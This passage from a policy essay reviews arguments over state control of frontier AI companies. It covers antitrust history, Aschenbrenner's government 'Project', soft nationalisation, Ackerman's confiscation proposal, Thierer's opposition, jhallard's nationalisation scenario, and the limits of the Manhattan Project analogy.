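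### O'Keefe's antitrust cases

O'Keefe, who also worked on policy at OpenAI, asked in 2020 how national security had affected American antitrust enforcement. O'Keefe said there were twelve case studies but numbered and tabulated only eleven. They range from German sabotage plots in the First World War to a 2015 Pentagon proposal to review defence mergers itself.

O'Keefe coded each case on five points. The first was whether the security concern arose from the same conduct as the antitrust complaint. If a company sold both guns and butter, and officials threatened its merger with another butter maker to get cheaper guns, O'Keefe would call that use of antitrust "indirect". The other points were whether the government sued or held back, whether the president took part, whether security and economic reasons conflicted, and which prevailed.

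The study reached four conclusions:

1. Security concerns had entered antitrust decisions many times over the previous century.
2. The government rarely used antitrust to punish a company for an unrelated security reason. Four cases involved an indirect use, and in only one of them, against United Fruit, did the government become harsher.
3. Economic reasons had gained weight. Security won all four conflicts dated between 1940 and 1972, but only one of the three after that.
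4. Presidents often settled the conflicts, taking part in five of the seven.

O'Keefe warned that the sample was small, that secret records might contain other cases and that a trained historian might have found more. The study also treats the whole wave of defence mergers as one case, although an official panel had counted more than 300 such deals in the fifteen years to 1994.

The third finding is the weakest. By chance alone, both economic victories would fall among the last three of the seven conflicts about one time in seven. The list omits the 1949 suit against AT&T, in which the Defense Department helped the company get a lenient settlement. Including it would strengthen the trend. But O'Keefe also discusses a recent case against the chipmaker Qualcomm, in which an appeals court cited security concerns when it suspended an order against the company. Counting that as a security victory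 would make the later record two economic victories and two security victories.

It is also doubtful that the AT&T break-up was a victory for economics. O'Keefe wrote that President Reagan sided with the Justice Department, which is hard to reconcile with Kauper's account of a reluctant White House.

The second finding has held up in a narrow sense, but this did little to protect AI companies, because officials who seldom misuse one power may still misuse another. When the government wanted to punish Anthropic in 2026, it used procurement law.

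### A government project, or control in pieces

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to surpass humans soon and to decide the balance of military power. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from foreign spies, and that no government would leave it in private hands once officials understood what it could do. He called the government effort "the Project" and compared it with the Manhattan Project. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like Boeing's with the Pentagon, so the state would not have to confiscate them.

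Others expected "soft nationalization", in which the government would add one power at a time: reporting rules, inspections, limits on customers, approval of large training runs and perhaps seats on company boards. On this view, buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would be slow, expensive and open to legal challenge, and officials could get most of what they wanted without it. Events up to December 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, though his deadline has not passed. This forecast was also much easier to fulfil, because almost any new rule counts as a step towards it, even a duty to report training runs, which gives the state far less control than a power to forbid them.

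### The case for public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He treats this as a question of sovereignty. He believes AI is a weapon of mass destruction, so a handful of executives should not decide what happens to it. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ackerman argues that the public never agreed to bear that risk, and that success in the market gives the companies no right to impose it. He also objects that paying the owners would reward them for creating the danger. He contrasts his plan with France's nationalisations of the 1980s, which compensated owners generously.

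Ackerman's premise does not depend on his dislike of the industry, since many people who admire the companies would also object to a private group taking a one-in-ten risk with everyone's life. His choice of the Defense Production Act is much weaker, because the Act's power to take property expired in 1953 and required compensation while it was in force. The Constitution also requires just compensation for private property the government takes. Nor would public ownership settle how officials used the technology. The state owned the whole Manhattan Project, and the scientists who objected to its plans had little say.

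### The case against it

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and what he calls the "soft" kind, meaning government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes. Thierer argues that competition is how people find out which designs or products work, since nobody knows in advance, and that an official with shares in one company has a reason to favour that company's. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

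His appeal to history is only partly convincing. The Air Force did back the wrong idea in molecular electronics, and the Bell monopoly kept rivals' telephones off its network for decades. But military orders paid for the early chip industry, and the government increased invention outside telecommunications when it made Bell license its patents for free. These examples are stronger evidence for his worry about officials choosing one design than for a general rule against intervention.

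In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, raises a different objection. jhallard assumes that a determined government can change any law in its way, and asks what would be left of the company after nationalization.

The essay imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model to stop refusing certain military tasks. Staff comply, but more slowly. Three or four senior researchers leave, and reorganising their teams delays other work. Investors begin to worry about political risk just as the company needs money for computing contracts worth billions of dollars. The government guarantees those debts and demands board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff, and the models fall behind. Customers leave, so the company also loses the data it uses to improve the next model. The government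 ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the best.

This story is invented, and Anthropic's real dispute did not follow it. The company announced more advanced models in April and June 2026, after the Pentagon had designated it a risk. But the story begins with a company being forced to work, whereas the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic. The essay's best real evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up by early 2026. This suggests that even willing experts may be worth less outside the team they came from.

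### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

By 2026 the Manhattan Project had become a common comparison for AI. A congressional commission on China recommended a programme like it in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison. She thinks too much depends on one person in both cases, since an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can make a release decision that may eventually harm millions of people.

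The comparison fails after that decision. Governments do not release nuclear weapons to the public, but an AI company may give a powerful model to anyone who wants it, and the harm then depends on what many separate users do. A plan for guarding a few weapons is little help with that problem. The wartime project is also a poor guide to industry. The Army built an industry that had no private customers and that DuPont was eager to leave, whereas AI companies built theirs before the government decided how much of it to control.

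### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over state control is about whether a government could still use a company's knowledge after coercing it. Aschenbrenner's project depends on the researchers' cooperation, and Ackerman's confiscation depends on them staying after the owners have gone. The older cases support both sides. The telephone network kept running under government control in 1918 because its managers stayed, while the powder plant built without DuPont's management produced far less than the one DuPont ran. jhallard adds that the answer may change if AI automates most of the research, because a company that now depends on 200 irreplaceable people might then depend on 15 executives, whom the government could replace or pressure much more easily. The government might therefore do better to wait than to use force now. Automation would also reduce researchers' influence,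 which Leung predicted for a different reason.

Groves hired companies to run the wartime atomic plants, so the Manhattan Project is better evidence that the state can own such work than that it can manage it. Ackerman's plan would need managers, and the people best able to do the job mostly work for the companies he wants to seize. Soft nationalisation avoids this problem by leaving them where they are, but officials would still need enough expertise to know what to ask for. jhallard worries that officials would reward whatever they could easily measure, such as paperwork and test scores.

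Civilian customers make a company less dependent on the state. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about 0.7 percent of its annual sales in early 2026, whereas a company like Northrop Grumman sold mostly to the military. By Leung's reasoning, the state should therefore have less power over AI companies than over aerospace firms. But the state can also put pressure on a company through those customers, as Hegseth did when he told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

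The number of rival suppliers may change fastest. jhallard counted three or four American companies able to build the best models. With that many, the government can replace one that refuses, as it did when it turned to OpenAI. It also has less reason to seize any of them. Merging them into a single project would remove the government's ability to switch suppliers, along with the competition Thierer values. If one company pulled far ahead, the government would be closer to Groves's position in 1942, when he told DuPont that no other firm could do the job.
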